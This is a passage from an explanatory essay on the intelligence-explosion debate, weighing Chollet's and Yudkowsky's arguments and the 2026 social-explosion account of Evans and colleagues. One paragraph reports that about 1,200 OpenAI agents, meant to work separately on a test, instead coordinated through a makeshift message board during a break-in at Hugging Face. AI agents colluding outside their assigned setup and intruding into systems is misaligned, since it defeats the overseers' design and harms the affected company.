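Chollet also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world, so the brain can't be what holds us back. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar. No genius has had a brain 100 times larger than normal, and the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets was no evidence about whether humans could. This reply shows convincingly that human variation doesn't set a limit on intelligence, but it doesn't show how much a machine with a better brain would achieve.

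Chollet then argues that building an AI system more intelligent than a person takes a whole civilisation, so no individual can do it, and that a superhuman AI could not build its successor alone either. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, which shows that one better mind can sometimes beat many weaker ones. But the same example also counts against arguments that rely on large numbers of copies. Yudkowsky thinks people combine their efforts badly because speech is slow, though, and copies of a machine might communicate much better.

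Chollet also thinks human brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, this would mean waiting for computers takes up only about 2% of research time. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's research at most fivefold. If the gain were fivefold, computing would take up about 80% of the time, and faster thinkers could speed up research by at most 25%.

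Both of his guesses could be roughly right only if the researchers changed their methods. Yudkowsky expects them to choose smaller experiments that use less computing power. His disagreement with Chollet is therefore partly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is still uncertain.

Chollet's last argument is that science already improves itself without exploding. Better tools help scientists make even better tools, yet he thinks scientific progress has been roughly linear because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancel out the gains. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially, and that some feedback loops are much faster than others. The chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, in which neutrons release more neutrons, is an example of a fast one.

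Yudkowsky is right that self-improvement doesn't have to be linear. But steady exponential growth isn't an explosion either, and he largely accepts Chollet's description of recent science, blaming the slowdown on human bureaucracy. He expects a single unified mind to avoid this problem, but nobody had tested that by 2017. The slowdown could also have come from a shortage of easy discoveries, which would affect a machine too.

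### An explosion of many interacting minds

Yudkowsky expects unity to be an advantage, but some researchers think great advances in intelligence come from societies. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next explosion to involve billions of people and even more AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city. They reject the picture of one enormous mind that improves itself.

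They argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" were also social. Primate intelligence increased with group size. Language allowed each generation to build on what the last had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over long periods. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

Evans and colleagues also see a kind of society inside individual AI systems. In an earlier study, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view. The models learned to do this even though developers had rewarded them only for correct answers. After encouraging this kind of conversation in experiments, the researchers concluded that it was responsible for the models' advantage on hard problems.

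Like Mitchell's objection, this account treats human intelligence as social, but it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because language models learned from the writing of countless people, Evans and colleagues think machines have already absorbed much of this social intelligence and can add to it by working together.

The history of earlier advances is weaker evidence about the future, because those advances may have been social only because evolution couldn't enlarge or copy brains quickly. Engineers don't have that problem. The debates inside reasoning models also show that one system can get some of the benefits of a group, which makes a single powerful machine more plausible.

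Groups of AI agents can already coordinate in ways nobody planned. In the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a test. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead worked together through a makeshift message board. However, breaking into a computer system demonstrates much less than the ability to design a better agent.

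The explosion Good described could still happen among many agents, even if no single agent is ultraintelligent. It would happen if groups of agents designed better agents, which then formed groups even better at design. Yudkowsky says it makes little practical difference whether a system is one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently.

But Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of the process, while Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind. If people have to approve decisions or supply judgement that machines lack, then by Amdahl's law they too limit how fast the whole society can improve. If people stopped taking part, progress would continue at nearly the same speed in Good's explosion, but much of it might stop in the mixed society that Evans and colleagues describe.
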